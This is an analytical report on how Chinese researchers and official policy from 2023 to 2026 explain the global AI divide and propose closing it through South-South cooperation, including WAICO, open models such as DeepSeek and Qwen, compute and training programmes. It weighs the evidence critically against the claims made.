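# Chinese scholars and think tanks on the global AI divide and South-South cooperation

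## Who the researchers are and the policy they write about

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese authors call it 智能鸿沟, which translators often render as "intelligence divide". An International Monetary Fund index of how prepared countries are for AI gives a rough idea of the gap's size. Yang (2026) reported in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* that advanced economies score 0.68 on the index, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index does not measure how much people in those countries use AI.

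Since 2023 the Chinese government has made the global AI divide a theme of its diplomacy, and researchers at Chinese universities and state institutes have written about its causes and remedies. They mainly propose South-South cooperation, which means aid, trade, training and technical exchange among developing countries. China counts itself as part of this group, the Global South, although it is also one of the two leading AI powers. A partnership between China and Laos, for example, is therefore called South-South even though it is very unequal.

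South-South cooperation is older than AI, and countries other than China practise it too. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, trace it to a desire for collective self-reliance and judge its results uneven. For example, Brazil's agricultural research agency took tropical farming methods to Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Yields rose in some regions, but the methods could degrade soil and strain water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to rework them. Sharma and Munga conclude that a country needs some ability of its own before it can adapt what a partner brings.

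Capacity-building in AI means helping a country gain the skills, institutions and equipment to use and govern the technology for itself. The term covers both a two-week seminar for officials and a data centre, though these leave the recipient in very different positions. The UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes shared computing infrastructure and schemes to let skilled workers move between countries among the possible forms.

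### The official line from 2023 to 2026

The official line is the position that Chinese government documents and leaders' speeches set out. On this subject, it has grown one initiative at a time, with much of the wording repeated.

In October 2023, Xi Jinping launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative* at a meeting of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It calls for open-source AI and assistance to developing countries, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI. It gives no sum or deadline for the assistance and names no programme.

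On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, without a vote. China led the drafting, and ABC News reported over 140 sponsors in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarised the resolution's aims as knowledge sharing, funding and capacity-building assistance for non-military AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to provide funding. American support sets this resolution apart from the later Chinese initiatives.

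In September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the UN in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. The plan has ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial use, training, data and safety. Training is the only area in which Wang said what China "will" do, and the only one for which he gave a number and a date: ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. In the other four areas, he said China "is ready to" work with others. He also proposed a "group of friends", a standing circle of UN member states interested in the subject.

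In July 2025, two announcements came on the same day at the World AI Conference, the annual state-backed gathering in Shanghai. One was the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its fourth point covers helping the Global South gain real access to AI through power supply, networks and data centres. Its twelfth urges "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets with developing countries. This wording applies to all the leading countries and does not commit China to any particular share of the work. The other announcement was Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, recorded in the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

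In September 2025, Li presented a further scheme in New York, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It invites every country to run five campaigns applying AI to public well-being, science, industry, culture and the training of talent, with an emphasis on using AI in hospitals, schools and factories. It offers developing countries policy exchange, shared practice and jointly developed teaching materials, but contains very little detail about who would supply the compute (chips and data centres) needed to run these applications.

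In June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, that placed AI within a general account of world order. Orange Wang of the *South China Morning Post* reported that its main position on new fields such as AI and outer space is that the UN should keep the central role and the existing system needs adjusting, not replacing. This promises developing countries a voice more than resources. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) read the paper as balancing global ambition with financial restraint.

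On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and quotes Xi calling the organisation an answer to the Global South. The conference also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports a pledge that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world.

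### WAICO on paper and in practice

WAICO is the most substantial item in this sequence because it is meant to outlast any single speech. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists its priorities as, first, capacity-building through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research; second, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and third, supporting the UN's goals. CCTV News added that members would remain free to cooperate with third parties and would face no "unnecessary" restrictions on their own AI development. That reassurance is presumably aimed at governments that also buy American technology.

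WAICO's relation to the UN is less clear than the official texts suggest. In 2023 China's foreign ministry supported talks within the UN framework about an international institution. But the WAICO agreement, as summarised in the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), creates an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai. When a reporter asked on 17 July how the new body related to the UN's own AI platforms, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had always favoured governance under the UN. His answer, as reported for Xinhua by 董 (2026) in *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*, mentioned no formal link. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

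Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). At a briefing three days later, the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and said China was the first to ratify. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua's report on the briefing (曹 and 孙, 2026), shows that the organisation was still being set up. In late 2026 WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a list of members, but its benefits to poorer countries were still only intended.

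In October 2026 China released a progress report on the 2024 capacity-building plan. The report describes access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal, according to 李 and 谢 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A foreign ministry spokesman added that every country should gain the underlying ability to develop AI on its own. A Chinese scholar who argues for self-reliance in Africa or Southeast Asia is therefore repeating government policy. Any departure from that policy would have to appear elsewhere, for instance in what the scholar writes about reliance on Chinese suppliers.

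### The institutions and their ties to the state

Most of the authors work at universities, and Chinese universities are public bodies with Communist Party committees. Some authors are still much closer to government than others.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has two relevant centres. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded in November 2018, lists advising decision-makers on policy among its purposes. Since October 2019 it has held fourteen rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. These are "Track 2" talks, in which people outside government discuss what their governments may later negotiate. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance deals more directly with development. It runs a hub with the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, and has published a report on jointly built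 and shared AI infrastructure. Xiao Qian, who has contributed to this literature, moved from CISS to the institute, so papers from the two centres are not always independent of each other.

The institute's dean is Xue Lan, probably the best-connected scholar in the field. He is also dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on the UN's Committee of Experts on Public Administration, according to the introduction to Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. In May 2026 he joined a discussion that US senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. In these positions Xue helps to shape official policy as well as comment on it, so when he and a government document agree, either may have influenced the other. Xue's vice-dean, Liang Zheng, also appears often in the press.

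The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the closest of all to government. It is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is in charge of telecommunications and much of industrial policy. CAICT's reports are useful for their data and for understanding how the ministry breaks down a problem, but they are unlikely to criticize the ministry's approach.

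Fudan University in Shanghai hosts the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, launched at the opening of the 2025 World AI Conference. Fudan's president, Jin Li, is its director, and a university vice-president, Chen Zhimin, is executive director. In *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), the centre acknowledges "strong support from national and Shanghai authorities". At the 2026 conference it released an index of AI governance in 40 economies, led by Gao Qiqi, and a report on governance trends, led by its secretary-general, Yao Xu. Yao's team used the government's 2025 action plan as the baseline for a year of tracking. The centre is also a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, so it takes part in the cooperation that its researchers assess.

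The last group, at Zhejiang University and in Wuzhen, writes for the World Internet Conference. The conference began in 2014 as an annual meeting in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province, with China's internet regulator among the organisers. It became an international organisation in 2022. The group's reports have a sponsor with a diplomatic purpose, like Fudan's reports at the Shanghai conference.

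### Why the outlet matters

A scholar may publish in a journal, speak at a state conference and write for a Party newspaper within a year, and the three are not equally good evidence of what the scholar thinks.

Scholars write journal articles for other specialists. They have room for definitions, rival explanations and doubts, and they need to add something to earlier work. The articles are still not free of politics. Chen runs the Fudan centre and edits its new journal, which a state publishing house in Shanghai prints. Speeches to a Chinese academic audience can be franker about China's difficulties and ambitions. Xue's talk on China's own adoption of AI was given at a Tsinghua conference and first published on the messaging platform WeChat. He said that outside a few sectors there had been "much anticipation but little tangible progress", and he described a long-term competition in which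 China could come to shape global technology. Diplomatic texts on AI as a public good for all humanity have little of that competitive language.

The audience for a report released at a state conference includes officials, ministers from other countries and company executives. Guests at Fudan's 2026 forum included Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications and officials from the UN and Cambodia, and Alibaba's cloud business co-organised the event. Chen told CGTN's *World AI Conference* that the reports would "showcase the perspective and stands of China and the Global South". Such reports can still contain careful measurement, but their stated purpose is to promote those views.

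Newspapers and television further narrow what researchers get to say, because an editor chooses the questions and quotations. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its readers include officials who look to it for the approved wording. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media from outside the mainland, *People's Daily* wrote that the 2024 plan "demonstrates China's vision and responsibility as a major AI power". CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, and *China Daily*, its main English-language newspaper, are aimed at foreigners. Three days after Li announced the AI+ initiative, *China Daily* published excerpts from an interview with Liang as *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

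Yang's article in *China Daily*, for example, attributes every danger it describes to rich countries and presents Chinese projects as the way out. In it, Jiang Tianjiao of the Fudan centre warns that data may come from the South while the profits stay in the North, and he names ChatGPT. Other experts warn of lock-in, where a buyer can't change suppliers without great difficulty or expense. Jiang may well hold a fuller view than the one printed. In an article like this, silence about the risks of Chinese suppliers is only weak evidence of an author's views, but an explicit warning would be strong evidence because the author would have had every reason to leave it out.

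## How they explain the AI divide

Chinese researchers largely agree that the AI divide is between a few countries that have the chips, money and models and most others, which pay for access. They agree less about its cause. Some stress how technology, capital and politics combine, some point to the weak starting position of poorer governments, and some blame a Western domination that they trace back to colonial times.

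### Three stages and an "impossible trinity"

*Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the report from the Zhejiang and Wuzhen group, treats the AI divide as the third stage of an older problem. The first stage was unequal access to the internet, and the second was unequal ability to use it. The third is a "systemic inequality" in compute, algorithms, data, talent, organisation and rules. Fang, Zhao and colleagues think this stage is harder to notice than the earlier ones because unequal results look like the output of a neutral technology. They also think a poor country has less control over it because foreign capital, technical standards and platform companies do much to produce it.

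They describe this stage in six dimensions, beginning with national readiness. To use AI well, a country needs networks, trained workers, industries that can absorb the technology and competent regulators. A country that lacks one may still run a pilot project but will struggle to extend it. Companies, the second dimension, differ in a similar way. More than 60% of large firms were piloting or running AI projects, against under 40% of the smallest, and fewer than 5% of generative AI projects had led to stable use and substantial returns. The third dimension is compute. Countries without data centres rent capacity abroad, which puts their health and financial records under foreign rules.

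The other dimensions are data, labour and rules. Models learn mostly from English text and data about life in rich countries, so they work poorly for speakers of many other languages. Top researchers move to where the compute is, while workers in poorer countries label data and moderate content for low pay. Rich countries write rules about the safety of the most advanced models, while poorer countries mainly want better harvests, clinics and schools. A companion study, the World Internet Conference's *Evolution Trends, Multidimensional Impacts and Cooperative Governance Paths*, adds that the AI race shifts environmental harm to vulnerable countries along the supply chain.

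Fang and colleagues identify an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics as the underlying cause of the divide. The phrase comes from economics, where it means that a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, but not all three. A true AI trilemma would need three goals that conflict in the same way.

The authors describe technological, financial and political obstacles. The technological obstacle is the computing cost of training, estimated at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which keeps most countries out. The financial obstacle is that a few American companies own models, cloud services and applications together and make it expensive for customers to leave. The political obstacle, in their account, is that governments restrict exports of advanced chips and form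 closed technology alliances. These obstacles reinforce each other, because expensive training favours whoever has capital and governments then protect the companies that result. The argument does not imply that a country that overcame two of the obstacles would have to accept the third.

The paper comes closest to describing a trilemma when it says that public, private and national interests are hard to reconcile. It argues that technology companies and security agencies have formed a community of interests at the public's expense. That could be one of a trilemma's three pairings, but the paper does not develop the other two, in which the public interest would combine with business or with the state. The World Internet Conference (2026), in its own summary, lists "high technological barriers, capital monopoly, and geopolitical walls", which are obstacles rather than a trilemma.

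The authors' main remedy, cheap open models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, only makes sense if the trinity is a set of obstacles rather than a trilemma. A country can reduce an obstacle, and reducing one should weaken the others, whereas a trilemma always forces it to give something up.

### Four asymmetries

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, start from what a government can do. They describe the AI divide as an intensified form of the digital divide, not a new problem that has succeeded it. About 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries. People who are offline generate little useful data, a country without compute cannot build local models, and a government without technical staff cannot check the foreign systems it buys. This account seems more accurate than a sequence of stages, because Rwanda,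 where only about 32% of people are online, faces the third stage before it has finished the first.

Cai and Guan sort the causes into four asymmetries. Infrastructure comes first because everything else depends on it. A data centre needs steady electricity, cooling and specialised maintenance, so a country without a reliable power grid may be unable to host one.

Capital and models are concentrated in a few countries, which gives those countries influence over standards as well as products. Companies produced over 90% of the significant AI models of 2025, and their home countries can turn company safety practices into standards that others follow. Cai and Guan also describe an imbalance between companies and governments. Google opened a research centre in Ghana, Microsoft has expanded its cloud service in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing across Southeast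 Asia, the Middle East and Africa. A government that builds on one company's platform tends to inherit that company's data standards and choice of models. Cai and Guan suspect that such companies may shape AI in the South more directly than any agreement between governments.

Regulatory spillover is the effect of a large power's rules outside its borders. Countries that want access to the European market, or European development money, have reason to copy EU law, and may face the costs of compliance before they have an industry to regulate. The United States influences other countries through chip export controls and cloud platforms, and China does so through cloud infrastructure, open models and digital projects abroad. Many governments combine European-style data law, American cloud services and Chinese networks, and their own regulators have to resolve any incompatibilities.

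The fourth asymmetry concerns influence in international bodies. Poorer countries have the most influence in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote but resolutions, including the widely supported 2024 one on AI capacity-building, are not binding. They have much less in standards bodies, export control arrangements and bilateral technology deals, which have more effect on what a country can buy or build. An American rule on chip exports, for example, binds sellers whether or not the buyers' governments had any say in it.

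Cai and Guan oversimplify this a little, since most technical standards are voluntary and one of the bodies they name, the International Telecommunication Union, is open to all UN members. Standards gain force when manufacturers adopt them and when regulators write them into rules. The barrier for a poor country is often the cost of sending engineers to years of meetings. Countries can share that cost through regional organisations, but Cai and Guan observe that those most in need of collective action are the least able to pay for it.

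The four asymmetries build on one another. Infrastructure and capital limit what a country can do, which shapes how it thinks about governance. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates can treat AI governance as industrial policy, while countries without compute treat it as a question of aid. Cai and Guan therefore warn against "Southern romanticism", which overlooks differences of capability and interest within the South. Their warning qualifies the official line in Chinese diplomatic texts, which usually present the Global South as one group with common demands.

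### Centre and periphery

Lü and Che (2025), in *The Global South's Collaborative Practice in Digital Geopolitical Reconfiguration*, attribute the AI divide to the relationship between rich and poor countries. Both work at the School of Marxism of Beijing Normal University. They draw on an old idea in development theory, that a poor periphery stays poor because it sells raw materials to a rich centre and buys back finished goods, and they treat data as the raw material.

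Lü and Che describe a closed loop that they call "data colonialism", a term they take from Western scholars. In their account, Western companies control undersea cables and so influence where data flows. The companies collect data from users in the South and train models on it. The models then spread English and Western values to the same users, which strengthens the companies' position.

Their evidence is uneven, and it is strongest on language. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a collection of web text that developers widely use to train models, while low-resource languages of Africa, the Americas and Oceania account for about 0.1%. That imbalance would make models worse in those languages regardless of anyone's intentions.

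The argument about cables is weaker. Lü and Che note that Africa's internet cables largely follow colonial telegraph routes and pass Western Sahara and Eritrea without a branch. But coastlines constrain the routes of both telegraph and internet cables. Present politics may explain the missing branches, since Western Sahara is disputed territory and Eritrea is one of the most closed states in the world. Lü and Che also describe the 2Africa cable as one of several private projects led by Google and Meta, although Meta's partners in it include African operators and the international arm of China Mobile.

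Jiang Tianjiao gives a more modest and practical warning about data and profits, which Yang reported. Countries in the South produce valuable local data, such as data on how people work and speak, but often send it abroad for processing because they lack the computing power to store, clean and train on it. Foreign companies build the general models, and developing countries are left to adapt them or build small local ones. Jiang calls this "hierarchical stratification" rather than a division of labour.

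Jiang presents this as a danger but does not measure how much data leaves or who profits. The mechanism is plausible, and it does not depend on the nationality of the company receiving the data. A Laotian hospital's records leave the country whether they go to a data centre in China or in California.

Lü and Che's own article also complicates the centre-periphery picture. They divide the South into leading, catching-up and basic countries, put China and India at the top, and describe how the two compete for influence. They write that India wants its digital identity and payment systems to replace China's digital projects abroad. A smaller country in the South therefore deals with powerful states in both the North and the South.

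### How wide the gap is

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. Cai and Guan cite an online directory's figures of 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. Africa has just under 6% of the American number. Fang and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, measure capacity instead and put Africa's share of the world's data-centre total below 1%.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things against different totals. A server room and a vast industrial site each count as one data centre, whereas capacity reflects size. If, for example, the United States had 40% of world capacity and Africa 1%, Africa would have 2.5% of the American capacity spread over 6% as many centres, so its average centre would be less than half the size of an American one.

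Data-centre counts are also misleading about China. The same directory lists 369 Chinese data centres, fewer than the roughly 500 each in Germany and Britain, although China does not have less AI capability than either. Cai and Guan give a second American figure of over 5,400, from Stanford University's yearly statistical report, the AI Index, and do not reconcile it with the first. None of these numbers shows how many centres contain chips suitable for AI.

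Cai and Guan, again using the Stanford index, report that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, or 83% of the world total, and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. For 2024, Fang and colleagues give $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The ratio therefore roughly doubled in a year, if the two editions of the index are comparable.

Figures for private investment leave out state money, which plays a large part in Chinese industrial policy through government funds and local authorities. Cai and Guan list government AI funds as a separate indicator of a country's capability but give no amount for China. The figures also tend to miss what large companies spend from their own revenue. The ratio of 23 to 1 therefore probably overstates the difference in total resources. China could also hardly be one of the two main producers of AI models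 on a twenty-third of the American budget unless it had other money or used its money much more efficiently.

The Fudan centre has tried to combine many such measures. *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Global AI Governance Index), by 陈, 高 and colleagues (2026), scores 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The team rescaled 37 indicators, from supercomputers to public trust in AI, and averaged them with equal weights at each level, so each dimension makes up a quarter of the total. The United States came first with 77.5 points out of 100, followed by China with 71.4 and France with 57.6. India scored 48.0, and the average was 39.3.

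The 40 economies differ most in capability, where the median score was about 22, compared with about 47 for responsibility. The United States scored 95.9 on capability, at least 18 points more than China, whose score was slightly below its 78.0 for responsibility. China led on inclusiveness with 75.1, compared with 60.4 for the United States. Overall, the American lead was six points.

Chen and colleagues say openly that their framework closely matches China's ideas on AI governance. Several indicators reward things that China does a lot of. One counts multilateral initiatives on AI for the South, so a diplomatic proposal raises a country's score before it has any results. Another counts how many Southern countries a nation's cloud companies reach. Chen and colleagues treat this reach as capability, while Cai and Guan treat it as a possible source of lock-in.

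The aid scores are the least reliable. One indicator uses OECD data on "untied" aid, which normally means aid the recipient can spend on suppliers from any country. The Fudan team instead praises Chinese aid for having no political conditions, but a loan without political conditions can still require the use of Chinese contractors. China also does not report its aid to the OECD as Western donors do. The team estimated some national values and filled gaps with data from similar countries, but does not say which of China's scores it obtained this way. The index is good evidence that capability is very unequal, but much weaker evidence that China shares it most generously.

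### China's place in the explanation

Most of these writers blame the West. Fang and colleagues blame the "Silicon Valley model" and export controls. 史 and 郑's opinion piece *DeepSeek助力“全球南方”强化“数智主权”* blames American power over chips and cloud services. 寰宇平's commentary *让人工智能成为全球发展的普惠引擎* accuses "individual developed countries" of deliberately breaking up the AI supply chain. This closely follows the official line, since the 2023 initiative already objected to "exclusive groups" that hold others back.

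Export controls explain China's difficulties better than Africa's. The American controls that Cai and Guan list began in October 2022 and were aimed mainly at China. By then, many African countries already lacked reliable power, internet connections and data centres. An American rule of January 2025 would have affected many more countries, but the US government dropped it that May. Controls can still hurt poorer countries indirectly, by limiting what Chinese suppliers can offer and by making future supplies uncertain. Fang and colleagues mention this uncertainty but do not estimate its cost.

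The argument about capital is stronger, because American investors and companies dominate private funding. But it leaves out China's part in the concentration of model production. Cai and Guan state that the United States and China are the two leading producers, and that all other countries in Stanford's selected statistics together contributed fewer than ten significant models in 2025. If poorer countries are harmed because so few countries make the models, China is one of those few. According to the Chinese version of the Zhejiang-Wuzhen report, about 90% of the world's data centres are in North America, Europe and East Asia, which includes China.

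Two reports that the Fudan centre released in the same month treat China differently. The index describes China as a front-runner among Southern countries and a possible reference for the rest. When Cai and Guan grade the capability of Southern countries, they leave out the category "high" because virtually no country in the South comes near the United States or China.

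## How Chinese cooperation is meant to close the gap

Most of the Chinese proposals start with open models. A developer can give a finished model to any number of countries at almost no extra cost, whereas each new data centre or training course needs its own funding.

### Open models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. A ministry or hospital can run it on its own machines, keep its records in-house and adjust the model with local examples (fine-tuning). With a closed model, the ministry or hospital sends each question to the owner's servers and pays for the answer, and the owner can change the price or the model.

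Fang and colleagues base their case for DeepSeek on this difference. They compare the owners of closed models to landlords who collect rent from countries that can't build an alternative. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and tries to use less computing power. Its V3 model is a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that good design can replace some of the spending on chips. They call the result an "intelligent public good" and expect local teams to inspect it, adapt it and eventually develop AI of their own.

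In economics, a public good is something people can use without leaving less for others and can't easily be kept from using. Downloadable model parameters nearly fit this definition, but computing time doesn't, because two clinics can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. Fang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for technology that should be accessible and accountable even though companies profit from it.

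Their practical proposals also show that free models are not enough. They want international organisations, foundations and companies to support regional centres that offer shared computing time, testing tools and help with adapting models. They write that the main bottleneck for most developing countries is often the organisational capacity to turn models into services. For example, a health ministry gains little from downloading a model if it has no engineers to connect it to patient records.

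Chen and Zhang Shuyan, a research assistant at the Fudan centre that Chen runs, connect open models to sovereign AI in *The Rise of "Sovereign AI" in the Global South* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Sovereign AI is a state's effort to produce and control AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. They note that Jensen Huang, who promoted the idea in 2024, had a commercial interest in it as head of the American chipmaker Nvidia. They argue that a state needs control over AI more than ownership of every part, so it can import technology and remain sovereign if it decides how the systems run on its territory.

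Zhang and Chen say China contributes by combining open models with local deployment. One of their examples is a scheme in Guangxi, a Chinese region bordering Vietnam. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou do the research, Guangxi assembles the systems, and Southeast Asian countries apply them. Zhang and Chen think such tailored projects leave partners room for autonomy, but this division of work keeps research and assembly in China.

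A Ugandan project fits their formula better because a local team adapted the general ability that Alibaba supplied. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, reports that the team built a model called Sunflower on Qwen 3, one of Alibaba's open models. Sunflower covers 31 Ugandan languages and supports uses in health care, education and public administration. Yao gives no figures for how many people use Sunflower or how well it works.

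Cai and Guan, who also write for the Fudan centre, are more cautious about openness. Most developers of "open source" models publish the parameters but withhold the training data and technical details. Cai and Guan say users can't independently audit these models or substantially change their core behaviour. Zhang and Chen, by contrast, claim that transparent code lets governments examine a model's logic and check that its answers fit national values and rules.

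Cai and Guan have the stronger argument on auditing. The code shows how the network calculates, but the behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read as a set of rules. Cai and Guan may understate what users can change, since fine-tuning can teach a model to work in a new language. A government that holds the parameters can also test the model as often as it likes, though it still won't know which texts shaped the answers.

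Licences are a smaller obstacle. The licence for Meta's Llama, the best-known American open model, restricts commercial applications with more than 700 million monthly users. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, and Qwen's terms vary by version. Llama's limit hardly matters to a Ugandan start-up, but the start-up does need to check which version of Qwen it has downloaded.

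Cai and Guan's remaining objection, the most serious for poor countries, is that even when a model is free to download, users must still pay for the specialised chips and technical staff needed to fine-tune and run it.

### Brazil and Indonesia

Zhang and Chen use Brazil and Indonesia as examples of sovereign AI. Brazil's 2024 plan assigns about $4 billion to AI, including $2.49 billion for business innovation and $891 million for infrastructure and development. In May 2025 Brazil and China signed agreements on training specialists and jointly training large models. Longsys, a Chinese memory-chip company, bought a Brazilian manufacturer and committed 859 million yuan to expanding a plant that packages and tests chips.

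Zhang and Chen also write that the AI agreement should bring 23 billion reais in investment. Yao gives the same figure for Brazil's whole national AI plan, so Zhang and Chen may have mistaken Brazil's own budget for investment resulting from cooperation with China.

American companies do much of the capacity-building in the Brazilian case. IBM and the University of São Paulo set up a laboratory for Portuguese-language models. Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais of investment over three years and free AI courses for five million people.

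Indonesia has about 57 million people without a stable internet connection and expects to be nine million digital workers short by 2030. Huawei has upgraded a mobile network there, and Tencent has promised $500 million by 2030 for a third data centre and related infrastructure. In June 2025 the payments arm of GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, moved to Alibaba's data centre in Jakarta. The data stay in Indonesia while a Chinese company runs the machines, which is what Zhang and Chen mean by control without ownership.

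Zhang and Chen conclude that sovereign AI has markedly raised the two countries' technological level, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They list strategies, laws, contracts and investments but do not compare what either country could do before and after. They also chose the two partly because both had already made progress. Neither case includes a local system built on a Chinese open model, so neither tests the formula they recommend. The cases do show that middle-income countries with large markets can attract Chinese and American suppliers at the same time.

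The last part of the article, on what China should do, mostly describes and endorses existing government policy. It contains little advice that would be new to officials.

### Compute

Chinese companies can help more with running models than with training them. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, but a single server can run it once it is trained. Zhang and Chen cite a September 2025 assessment by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, that Chinese chips were catching up fast but could not yet fully replace foreign ones for training large models.

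CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a survey of the AI industry, has more encouraging results for running models. In CAICT's tests, some Chinese chips ran DeepSeek's R1 model about as accurately as DeepSeek had reported for Nvidia's H800. The comparison doesn't cover speed, price or power use. CAICT also reports that one machine with eight Baidu chips can run the full version of R1, which matters to a ministry that wants to use a model but doesn't plan to train one.

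Some of this equipment is already in use abroad. According to Yao, a company called Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips in Malaysia. In Cambodia, ByteDC offers government departments and banks a domestic cloud service that uses Huawei's technology. Tencent plans to spend over $150 million on cloud infrastructure and technology in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. The partner country has to provide reliable power, a network and enough paying customers. In return, it can process data at home and get faster service.

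The new data centres and cloud services that Yao names are in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but the shortage is worst in Africa. Zhang and Chen cite a forecast that Africa will need $10–20 billion of new investment in data centres by 2030. An investment the size of Tencent's Saudi project would cover about 1% of that. Yao recommends that China support data centres and green power in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America through partnerships between governments and companies, but does not specify an amount.

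Fang and colleagues advise poorer countries to build modest systems that match their budgets and needs instead of pursuing the most advanced equipment. This advice seems sensible for running existing models, but following it would not give a country the means to train its own leading model.

### Training and joint centres

China had promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Yao describes the third workshop in one series, which opened in Shanghai in October 2025 with 38 participants from 21 countries. They studied governance, ethics, industrial uses and education, and visited companies and research institutes. With fewer than two participants per country on average, a workshop like this can give a few officials knowledge and contacts. Yao does not report whether they used them after returning home.

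Other programmes are meant to train more people. Huawei has agreed to train 20,000 young Peruvians. Tianjin University of Technology and other Chinese institutions helped Colombia's education ministry train teachers, with 125 in the first group. These figures, like Microsoft's five million Brazilians, count training places or people and do not measure the skills gained.

Joint centres could last longer than courses if they have staff and money. Zhang and Chen mention a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation (BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). They present it mainly as a way to give developing countries a stronger voice and report no projects from it. By contrast, China and Laos are using a centre they run together to develop LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao texts and released in September 2025. Yao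 gives no figures for its use.

Applications provide the strongest evidence of results beyond attendance. By April 2026 the Chinese weather service had installed its early-warning system, Mazu, in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries could use it through the cloud. On Malaysian palm plantations, a Chinese company's system for finding ripe fruit reportedly raised yields by more than 10%. Yao does not say what those yields were compared with, or whether Mazu's warnings reached people in time.

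Yao is fairly frank about these weaknesses, warning that cooperation may transfer little real capacity if it stops at equipment purchases, access to platforms or short courses, and that some Chinese projects are still unproven in continued operation. The report also classes China's work as North-South rather than South-South cooperation, which at least indirectly acknowledges how far China's capabilities differ from those of its partners.

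### Applications before the frontier

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean, thinks most countries can benefit from AI without catching up in frontier research. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to develop the largest models, but that every country has uses for AI and people can innovate while applying it. He described advancing the technology as the first half of the process and applying it across industries as the second.

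This goal is more modest than the official one of independent AI development, and more realistic for a country such as Laos. But a country that becomes good at applying models still needs others to make them, so Xue's approach would narrow the gap in use much sooner than the gap in development.

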